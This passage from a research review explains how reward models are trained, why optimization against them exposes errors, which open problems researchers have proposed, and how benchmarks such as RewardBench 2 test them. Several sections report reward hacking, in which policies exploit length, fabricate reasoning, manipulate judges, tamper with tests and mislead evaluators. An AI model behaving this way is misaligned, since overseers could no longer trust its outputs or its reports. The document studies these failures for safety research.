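# How reward models generalize and where they are unreliable: the research directions

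## What a reward model is and why its errors matter

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict which of several responses people would prefer. Developers of language models rely on reward models because human judgement is slow and costly. A training run often goes through thousands or even millions of batches of responses (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and no team of people could read them all. So people judge a sample, and the reward model learns to reproduce their judgements and scores the rest.

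The best-known use of reward models is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model, called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now often reward correct answers directly instead of using a reward model. Open-ended requests rarely allow such a check. According to Lambert, the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, therefore ends with a stage that combines automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

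Training a policy against a reward model changes the responses the reward model has to score. A reward model that does well on the responses people labelled may therefore do badly on the ones the policy writes later.

### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A labeller sees two responses to a prompt and marks the better one. Comparisons are popular because they are easier to make than ratings. Someone who could not say whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 can often say which of two answers is more accurate. Labellers may also rank a longer list, which developers split into pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, according to Lambert. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs.

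A language model can do the labelling, either alone or alongside people. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing body of work that takes this approach. In one early case, a language model provided the harmlessness labels and humans provided the helpfulness labels.

A reward model usually starts as a copy of an existing language model. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token. It normally uses the hidden state to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers add a small layer, the scalar head, that turns the hidden state at the end of the response into a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on training reasoning models, describes a typical recent reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open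 model with 72 billion parameters, with a linear layer as the scalar head. The developers trained it for a single pass through the preference data, and longer training gave worse results.

Training needs a rule that connects scores to labels. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is then

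$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked the response with 2.0 and 1.31 if they picked the other. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward each other and eventually reverses their order. Disagreement between labellers leads to a narrow gap. If 73 of 100 people prefer the same response, a gap of 1.0 fits their labels best.

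The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 imply the same 73%, and adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore rank responses to the same prompt. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, a raw score doesn't show whether a response is good in absolute terms.

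The labels are also inconsistent and incomplete. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), an early application of the method to language models, found significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task in much the same way and were trying to be consistent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that labellers may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong. Labels also don't record why a labeller preferred an answer. If a labeller prefers a cautious medical answer to a short one, the label does not show whether caution, length or tone decided the choice. The reward model has to infer the reason from patterns across many pairs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a source of spurious correlations, because the model may reward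 a feature that merely tends to accompany good answers.

### Two ways to use the score

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler use. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay as they were. (Developers sometimes go on to fine-tune the policy on the winning responses, a method called rejection sampling.)

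RLHF does change the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this process can drive the policy toward a narrow set of odd responses that happen to score well, so developers charge it for moving away from its starting point. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

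Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before the training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures in nats (units of natural logarithm) how far the policy's outputs have moved from the copy's. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the copy to get a higher score.

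The objective has an exact solution, which Zhao derives. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

RLHF reweights the starting policy by multiplying the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. Real training only approximates this reweighting, because nobody can list every possible response.

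### Other kinds of reward model

A scalar head trained on preference pairs is the standard design, and three variants come up often enough to need a definition.

A generative reward model gives its judgement as text. It may name the better response, or write a critique and then a score. Developers can also read the score from the probability that the model assigns to a particular verdict. This approach lets the language model use its ability to reason when it judges, and seems to depend on that ability. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced a set of human preference labels across many tasks and languages, reports that the approach failed when it started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model but worked when it started from a related model that reasons before it answers.

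Process reward models score each step of a solution, which matters mainly for mathematics and other long chains of reasoning. A model that scores only the final answer will reward a correct result that rests on a faulty argument. Labeling each step can expose the fault, but human labels are expensive. Zhong and colleagues describe a cheaper method, in which a language model completes the solution many times from a given step and the step is scored by how often the final answer is right. This score measures how promising the step is, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct.

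Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can then train the policy directly on preference pairs with the same kind of loss. The policy's probabilities, compared with those of the frozen copy, act as an implicit reward. DPO removes the reinforcement learning loop, but it still learns from the same finite labels. In its basic form, it also never collects judgements on the responses the new policy writes. Zhao concludes that overoptimization remains possible with direct methods.

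### Three sets of inputs

Much confusion about how good reward models are comes from running together three different sets of inputs.

The training pairs are the comparisons the reward model learned from. High accuracy on them shows little, because a large model can memorize the labels.

Fresh pairs are new comparisons with prompts from the same source as the training pairs, responses from the same language models, and labels from the same sort of people. Developers measure accuracy on fresh pairs by setting some pairs aside before training. If the reward model picks the preferred response in 80% of a large random sample of fresh pairs, it will do about as well on another such sample.

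The statistical guarantee does not cover optimized responses, which are those a policy produces after training against the reward model or those best-of-n sampling keeps. The reward model's scores influenced which responses were produced or kept, so they are not a random sample from the source of the fresh pairs.

Length gives Zhao a simple example. Suppose labellers tend to prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model can learn that length predicts preference. On fresh pairs the prediction holds, since long answers there really do tend to contain more of what people want, and the measured accuracy is high. Now a policy trains against the score. It can earn reward by adding qualifications or by adding padding, and padding is easier. The optimized responses are long for a new reason, and the link between length and quality, which was real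 in the labelled data, gives way. (Goodhart's law is the general name for a measure that stops tracking its object once it becomes a target.)

In this example, the policy moves to responses unlike the labelled ones, which is a case of distribution shift. The KL penalty helps by limiting how far the policy can move. But optimization can also do damage without producing any new kind of response, by favoring familiar responses that the reward model already scores too highly.

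### How selection finds rare errors

Suppose a reward model ranks a policy's responses to a given prompt perfectly, except that 1 in every 1,000 is bad but gets the top score.

Testing on fresh pairs would hardly reveal this. A random pair includes a flawed response about 0.2% of the time, so the reward model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. But best-of-n sampling returns a flawed response whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With the same policy and reward model, that probability rises from about 0.4% at n = 4 to 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000.

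The exact solution for RLHF shows the same effect. Suppose 1 in 1,000 responses is flawed and scores one point higher than the rest, which all get the same score. At β = 1, the reweighting multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e, or about 2.7, so flawed responses make up 0.3% of the policy's output. Their share rises to 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1.

These numbers depend on a deliberately extreme assumption about errors. Real errors vary in size, and many are too small to make a bad response outscore a good one that the reward model scores correctly. The quality of responses also varies, so searching harder finds better responses as well as worse mistakes. Which effect is larger depends on how the errors are distributed among the highest scores, and an average over random pairs is a poor measure of that. Often the optimized responses improve for a while and then get worse as the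 score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

### The wedding parties

Reward hacking is gaining a high score through a flaw in the reward instead of through better work. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, describes an early case at OpenAI. Janus heard about it from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and worked at OpenAI when it happened. Christiano's team had accidentally trained a GPT policy too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the policy's text ended up at a wedding party. The story usually got there by a reasonable route, but at least once the policy inserted a section break, dropped its story and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

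Christiano later suggested that the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring continuation however the story began. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) quote this explanation in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes, but their own guess is that human labellers had consistently favoured wedding stories. Neither explanation comes with data, and the anecdote is second-hand. The team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, so "whatever the prompt" means any opening of a story.

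Still, the case illustrates the distinction between fresh pairs and optimized responses well. The sentiment model correctly rated a wedding as a happy event, but its score didn't account for whether an ending belonged to its story. Ordinary fiction rarely reveals this omission, because few ordinary stories suddenly turn to a wedding for no reason. The model could have been highly accurate on fresh pairs of ordinary stories while the policy failed on every prompt the team tried.

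## The research questions that have been proposed

An anecdote like the wedding parties shows that a reward model can fail under optimization, but not how often this happens, how much optimization it takes, or whether a better reward model would also have failed. Since 2022 several groups have published lists of questions they think researchers should answer. The lists overlap a good deal, although some groups mainly wanted to measure the failure and others wanted to argue that RLHF has limits no improvement will remove.

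### Questions left by an early experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then tracked the large model's score (the gold reward) as they optimized against a small model's score (the proxy reward). They end the paper with eight directions for further work.

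Two of these questions are about whether the results hold elsewhere. All the reported experiments used the InstructGPT setting. The curves looked similar in the WebGPT setting, but Gao and colleagues wanted to confirm this properly. They were also unsure that the synthetic setting matches real training, because reward models correlate substantially with one another. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, both scores can rise while the responses get worse, and the experiment won't show the decline.

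Gao and colleagues optimized with best-of-n sampling and one reinforcement learning algorithm. They suggest trying other algorithms and beam search, which extends only the most promising partial responses at each step. They also suggest studying repeated rounds, in which developers collect fresh human labels partway through and fit a new reward model. Their formula predicts that splitting a run into k rounds raises the final gold reward by an amount proportional to log k, so going from two rounds to four would help as much as going from one to two. This prediction relies on two simplifications that they want tested: that the formula's coefficients stay the same in every round, and that the distances the policy moves in each round add up.

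Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas predicted the gold reward well but failed on the proxy reward, the only one of the two that a developer can always see. A straight line fit the proxy reward fairly well but extrapolated badly, so they list the shape of the proxy curve as a separate problem. They also call for systematic work on reward models that withstand optimization better.

The remaining directions concern the policy. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and suggest testing more. They also suggest studying policies that manipulate the reward model, which they call adversarial. They thought their own models were too weak to do this and warned that the trends they found might not hold for models that could.

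They say the main limitation of their work is that the gold reward treats the labels as the truth, even though labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they want. For example, in an earlier experiment by other researchers, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Experiments with a synthetic gold reward cannot detect this kind of error.

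### Which problems better methods could solve

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sort the difficulties of RLHF into two classes. They call a problem tractable if better methods could deal with it inside RLHF. A problem is fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, so that developers must either avoid RLHF or add other safeguards. They describe the distinction as soft. These are the problems on their list that matter most for reward models:

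| Problem | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models generalize badly even from correct labels | Fundamental | A finite sample cannot perfectly represent an unlimited range of inputs, and the inputs in deployment always differ from those in training |
| Optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | Hacking stays possible as long as the reward model is imperfect |
| A reward function cannot easily express one person's values | Fundamental | Better models of people help, but none captures context perfectly |
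| Policies can mislead the people who judge them | Fundamental | Nobody can fully overcome human fallibility, especially under optimization pressure |
| Evaluating reward models is difficult and expensive | Tractable | Developers can run thorough and expensive evaluations |
| Training the reward model and policy together shifts the data | Tractable | Updating the two in step reduces the shift |
| The base model's biases affect the policy | Tractable | Developers can build better base models |

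The arguments for calling these problems "fundamental" are weaker than the word suggests. Casper and colleagues themselves call misgeneralization a marginal case, because better sampling of the training data can and should reduce it. A finite sample never covers every input, but this is true of all machine learning, including many systems that work well. This limit implies that some errors will remain, but not that they will be large or that optimization will find them. Similarly, saying that reward hacking is "always possible" doesn't establish how likely it is or how much harm it does.

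"Tractable" seems too generous a label for the problem of evaluating reward models. Developers mostly use reward models where nobody can write down the true reward, so they usually judge a reward model indirectly, by training a policy against it and having people rate the results. Casper and colleagues explain that this is expensive and noisy, and that the outcome may depend on the training algorithm and its settings. More money would pay for more runs, but the ratings would still measure human approval, which the reward model also learned from. Training and evaluation therefore tend to contain the same errors, and more ratings of the same kind would not expose a mistake that the raters share with the original labellers.

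Testing a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons does not require training a policy. However, Zhong and colleagues point out that reward models are sensitive to changes in style, subject and format, and a single set covers few such changes.

### Predicting how a reward model generalizes

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) pose more than 200 research questions, each roughly enough work for a graduate thesis. Several start from a controlled study by Clymer and colleagues, who tested reward models under many distribution shifts. They found that a reward model's accuracy on familiar data did not predict how well it generalized to a new kind of data. Knowing that the training set contained a few examples of the new kind did not improve the prediction.

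Anwar and colleagues want researchers to study directly how reward models generalize, and they ask for benchmarks that show the patterns. They also ask whether richer training signals, such as written critiques, would stop models from relying on spurious features. Another question is what a model learns when developers fix a fault, as they often do, by training on a few examples that exposed it. The model may learn a superficial feature of those examples because that is simpler than the intended lesson.

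One question is how far pretraining determines the concepts a language model uses, and how much fine-tuning can change them. This matters for reward models because they start from language models. The base model can also affect the reward model through the responses that people label. Casper and colleagues give the example of a base model that tends to sound confident when it is right. A reward model trained on comparisons of its responses will learn that confidence is good, and will then reinforce confidence in the policy whether or not the answers are correct.

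Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, still describe the relationship between reward modeling and distribution shift as poorly understood. They expect problems because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token sequences, and any training set contains almost none of them, so the reward model has to extrapolate. They also warn that good results are hard to interpret, because a policy's improvement may come from the reward model, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the data or the way the system samples its answers.

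Anwar and colleagues note that language models acting as judges favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output, and they ask how to make these judgements robust. They also ask whether another formula describes human preferences better than the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, they want precise versions of the proposals for scalable oversight, ways to evaluate work that people can no longer reliably check by themselves.

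### What theory would have to supply

Casper and colleagues are pessimistic partly because of mathematical results by Joar Skalse and others, who showed that many reward functions can fit the same human feedback even with unlimited data, and that proxies that can't be hacked are very rare in complex environments. If so, a learned reward will usually be wrong somewhere. The open problems in the theory of reward learning are mostly about how wrong the reward is and what a developer can still safely do with it.

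Subtracting one reward from another is not enough to measure the error, because two reward functions can assign different rewards and still rank all policies in the same order. Suppose an agent earns reward only by pressing a button, after which a light turns red or green at random. One reward function gives 1 for red and 0.1 for green, and another gives 0.1 for red and 1 for green. They disagree about every press, but both favour pressing the button as much as possible, whatever the odds of red, and they rank all policies identically. One open problem is to find the exact condition under which two reward functions rank policies identically in every environment. Theorists need this condition to build stricter measures of the distance between a learned reward and the true one.

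A related problem is how to optimize a reward that is known to be flawed. Much of the work on cautious optimization makes no specific assumptions about the flaw. If theorists knew what kinds of error a given training method produces, they might be able to guarantee that a certain amount of optimization won't lower the true reward. They also want a principled way to combine conflicting evidence about people's preferences, such as when people say they prefer one thing but regularly choose another.

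Most existing theorems describe a single agent that can observe everything relevant about its environment, and many assume unlimited data. Conversations with people fit this description badly because the policy cannot see the person's intentions. Open questions include how well the results extend to such settings, how many comparisons RLHF needs, and how much RLHF degrades when its model of human choice is wrong.

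### Searching for failures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists problems that require more adversarial experiments. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the research agenda of AISI's Alignment Project, distinguishes two sources of error in reward models. Label error occurs when the limits of human judgement lead to wrong labels, which the reward model then learns. Generalization error occurs when the reward model generalizes incorrectly to new responses, which can happen even if the labels are correct. The setup of Gao and colleagues isolates generalization error, since its labels are correct by definition.

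To study label error, AISI proposes experiments in which the judges see only part of a response. It also asks for ways to train reward models where human labels are expensive, for example by rewarding answers that are consistent with one another. To find errors of either kind, it suggests measuring a reward model's internal activity to flag when its judgements disagree with evaluations held back from training. It also proposes a contest in which one team builds a reward model with a hidden fault and other researchers try to detect it, as has already been done with policies.

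Developers fix only the hacks they catch, so repeated fixes could leave a policy whose remaining hacks are harder and harder to notice. AISI also asks whether a theoretical model, or experiments with deliberately flawed benchmarks, could predict when this happens. It knows of no prior work on the question.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), raises a similar concern. It describes how reward hacking escalates as policies become more capable. A policy first exploits surface features such as length, then fabricates reasoning that leads to an approved answer, then manipulates the judge, and finally tampers with the tests or tools used to check its work. The survey explains this with the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which holds that a reward compresses many human concerns into a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score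 the same. Optimization then favours whichever is easier to produce, and the policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared blind spots. The hypothesis fits the known cases but is loose enough to fit most others, so the order of escalation seems easier to test.

Wang and colleagues name oversight, autonomous agents and models that work with images as open challenges. Zhong and colleagues likewise point to long agent tasks and media other than text, and also to combining reward models with automatic checks.

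### Five approaches and four disputes

Most of these questions fall under five approaches. One is to measure static accuracy, the share of comparisons in a fixed benchmark in which a reward model picks the response labelled better. Nathan Lambert and colleagues did this with RewardBench, and others have since extended it to long texts (*Long-form RewardBench*, 2026) and research reports (*DeepResearch RewardBench*, 2026).

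In optimization experiments, researchers optimize a policy against a reward model and track a reference score, as Gao and colleagues did at OpenAI. According to Zhong and colleagues, Frick and colleagues ran the full RLHF process to find tests that take less compute and are related to its outcome. Theorists such as Skalse try to prove when a flawed reward is safe to optimize.

Audits look for features that a reward model wrongly rewards. AISI is asking for more audits, and Zhong and colleagues cite one that found a bias toward particular formatting in leading reward models and in some popular benchmarks. A last group of researchers traces a reward model's behaviour to its base model and training data. Anwar and colleagues' question about pretraining belongs here, as does work on what happens when a reward model is related to the language model that generated its training data.

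People working on these approaches disagree about four things. The most practical is whether a reward model's accuracy on a static benchmark predicts the results of training a policy against it. Benchmarks take far less compute than training runs, but they are a poor guide to choosing a reward model if the models rank differently once policies are trained against them. Clymer and colleagues' findings give some reason for doubt, though they concern accuracy on unfamiliar data rather than the quality of a trained policy.

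Researchers also disagree about whether the standards used to evaluate reward models are sound. Benchmarks compare a reward model's outputs with labels, and optimization experiments compare them with a gold reward. Either standard can contain the same errors as the reward model being tested.

It is also unclear whether failures change as policies become more capable. Gao and colleagues found about as much overoptimization in their larger policy as in their smaller one. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in various other environments where more capable agents were more likely to hack their rewards. The settings differ enough that both results could be right.

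The last dispute is whether better reward models would be enough on their own. Gao and colleagues treat robustness as something researchers can improve, while Casper and colleagues expect reward hacking to remain possible with any imperfect reward model and want other safeguards as well. AISI's question about uncaught hacks complicates the dispute, because developers could find fewer hacks either because the reward model has improved or because the remaining hacks are harder to see.

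## Testing reward models on fixed comparisons

Accuracy on fixed comparisons takes little compute to measure, and anyone can repeat the test. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 100 reward models on their benchmark but ran reinforcement learning with only 17.

A benchmark can also show where a reward model is weak. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on two sets of preference data, separately and together. The model trained on the first set scored 74.3% at spotting factual errors and 71.3% at spotting answers that missed the question. The model trained on the second set scored 62.9% and 93.7%, and the one trained on both scored 73.3% and 88.9%. A developer would struggle to identify these different weaknesses from the quality of the final policy alone.

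### The first benchmarks

Developers used to test reward models mainly on comparisons held back from older preference datasets. Labellers disagreed so often on these that accuracy could not rise much above 60–70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 2,985 comparisons in which one response is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the other response's code. The comparisons cover ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. In hard chat, the worse response is often a polished answer to a slightly different question. One reward model with 34 billion parameters picked the right response 96.9% of the time in ordinary chat but only 57.2% in hard chat, where guessing gives 50%.

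Many of RewardBench's chat comparisons pair a strong language model's response with a weaker one's, so a reward model could succeed by recognizing the stronger model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) mostly removed this clue by having GPT-4o write both responses and putting a subtle error in one. In the paper's example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct account of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong account scored 4.66.

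RM-Bench has three versions of each response: a short one, a detailed one, and a detailed one with headings and other formatting. The reward model with the best average (70.1%) was right 89.0% of the time when the correct response had the more elaborate style. When the wrong response had it, accuracy fell to 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. Another reward model seems to have favoured plainer answers, since it scored 69.4% when the wrong response was more elaborate and only 57.5% when the correct one was.

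*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) widened the range of tests to 49 real-world scenarios. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason, reports that *RMB* has 25,845 test items, with 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. *RMB* also added best-of-n tests, in which the reward model has to rank the best response above several others. A language model supplied the preference labels, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that model.

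Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both report that reward models with higher scores on their benchmarks tend to produce better policies. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but Liu and colleagues had only four reward models, and the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

Scores on all three benchmarks have since risen a lot. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page of published results lists top scores of 97.8 on RewardBench, 96 on RM-Bench and 89.3 on RMB, all from one version of Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from developers tuning their models to it. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed more closely for reward models the team had trained than for other developers' models.

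### How RewardBench 2 works

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. Most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from the tests that developers run on finished policies, so a reward model's score and a policy's score could agree partly because of the shared prompts. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty such tests to rule out overlap.

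In five of the domains, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt and passes only if the one correct response gets the highest score, so guessing gives 25%. The responses come from 20 language models, partly because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. The table shows the domains and the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average in the paper, 84.1.

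| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the incorrect responses | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a stated rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request they should refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a different question | 98.4 |
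| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are right | 81.2 |

The Ties domain needs its own scoring rule. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should prefer any of them to a wrong answer without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The score reflects both whether every right answer outscores every wrong one and whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

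Suppose the right answers score between 1.5 and 4.0 and the best wrong answer scores 1.0. The reward model passes the first test but fails the second, because the margin between the lowest right answer and the best wrong one is 0.5, while the gap between the highest and lowest right answers is 2.5. A policy trained on these scores could gain more by switching from "green" to "red" than by correcting "brown" to "green", and might end up giving the same answer every time.

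The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so the 160 instruction prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. With 160 prompts, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a small lead in that domain could easily be due to chance. In the Safety domain, the correct response is always the one that declines, so a reward model that favoured every refusal would score well. The original RewardBench guarded against this by including 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

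General-purpose language models also do well as judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5 and had the best math score among the leading models, 89.8, but scored below the leader on Focus. Wizwand now lists a top score of 92.1 on RewardBench 2, without naming the model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which has item-by-item results for 188 test subjects, still lists the benchmark as not saturated.

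### Does a high score lead to better responses?

Malik and colleagues first compared reward models' benchmark scores with their results in best-of-16 sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had not had preference training, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then scored the answers, and the researchers selected the one it scored highest for each prompt. The average quality of the answers selected using a reward model had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Of the benchmark's domains, Factuality was the most predictive. Focus and Ties were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

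This is good evidence that the benchmark helps with best-of-n sampling, but the 0.87 correlation depends on the set-up. Malik and colleagues also tried generating answers with stronger language models. Those models got so many answers right that the reward models had little to choose between, so the researchers kept the weaker one. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A developer choosing between two good reward models can expect less help from the benchmark than the correlation suggests.

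In the second study, Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged each policy's results on nine tests. The model scored 54.1 before training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy's score after PPO |
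|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, familiar prompts, decent benchmark score | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, familiar prompts, poor benchmark score | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified bad reward models, including some that Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained on reversed labels. But among the nine decent ones, its scores were almost no help in predicting which would produce the best policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, about 13 points below the highest score among the nine.

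The reward models with the three highest benchmark scores did badly when used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues had built them from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model, though both descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. The reward model with the top score, 72.9, was also the best of the 17 at picking from 16 answers, yet training against it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. A weaker KL penalty did not fix this.

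Seventeen runs with one policy and one algorithm can't show how general the lineage effect is, and only three of the reward models came from the other lineage. Malik and colleagues also don't establish what causes it. The effect doesn't seem to be specific to RewardBench 2, though, because the same mismatch appeared when they scored the 17 reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and another benchmark.

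They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training data and settings to a language model from the same lineage as the policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself. Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's creators, explained in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that the scores are a more direct guide for best-of-n sampling or data filtering. Other researchers dispute more broadly whether accuracy on fixed comparisons predicts the results of RLHF.

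### Rewording and translation

RewardBench 2 uses new prompts, but a reward model can also fail on a familiar prompt when the wording changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect which of the two responses ranks higher. The changes included paraphrasing the text, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation and renaming variables in code. Ten of the top reward models on RewardBench all lost accuracy on the changed items.

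In RewardBench's math items, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always gives it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the original score had come from the formatting. The scalar-head model that led on the original items also lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes.

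In one of the harsher changes, Wu and colleagues added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct code and "good" to every line of the incorrect code, which might make a human reader hesitate too. But ordinary paraphrases and typos also lowered accuracy, and those failures are harder to excuse.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On chat items, the average loss of accuracy under the 28 changes fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, and the model became more robust to changes that were absent from its training. However, its accuracy on the original chat items dropped from 93.6% to 90.5%. Fixing this fault, which a benchmark had exposed, also improved the final responses. When the researchers used the model to select or train on responses, a language model judge preferred the results to those from an ordinary reward model in up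 to 59% of cases.

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages, with about 2,870 comparisons in each, and added a task on judging translations. Generative reward models scored an average of 3% lower than in English. Scalar-head models and the implicit rewards of DPO models dropped by more than 8%, and the worst of them dropped by more than 13%. One scalar-head model scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. Averaged over all reward models, accuracy was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%).

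Some of the loss may come from the translations. Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate, removed items with serious errors, and found that scores were 1–3% higher with Google Translate than with a weaker translation system. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the original labels on 94–98% of a sample of the remaining items. However, the benchmark is based on the assumption that the better response in English is also better in every other language, so it can't test whether a reward model accounts for cultural differences.

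### Users who want different things

Most benchmarks label one response as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) makes the right answer depend on what the user asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in features such as formality, length and technical detail, and then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for the short formal response, and a request to explain it at a safety workshop for teenagers calls for the casual one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to check that the ranking stays the same.

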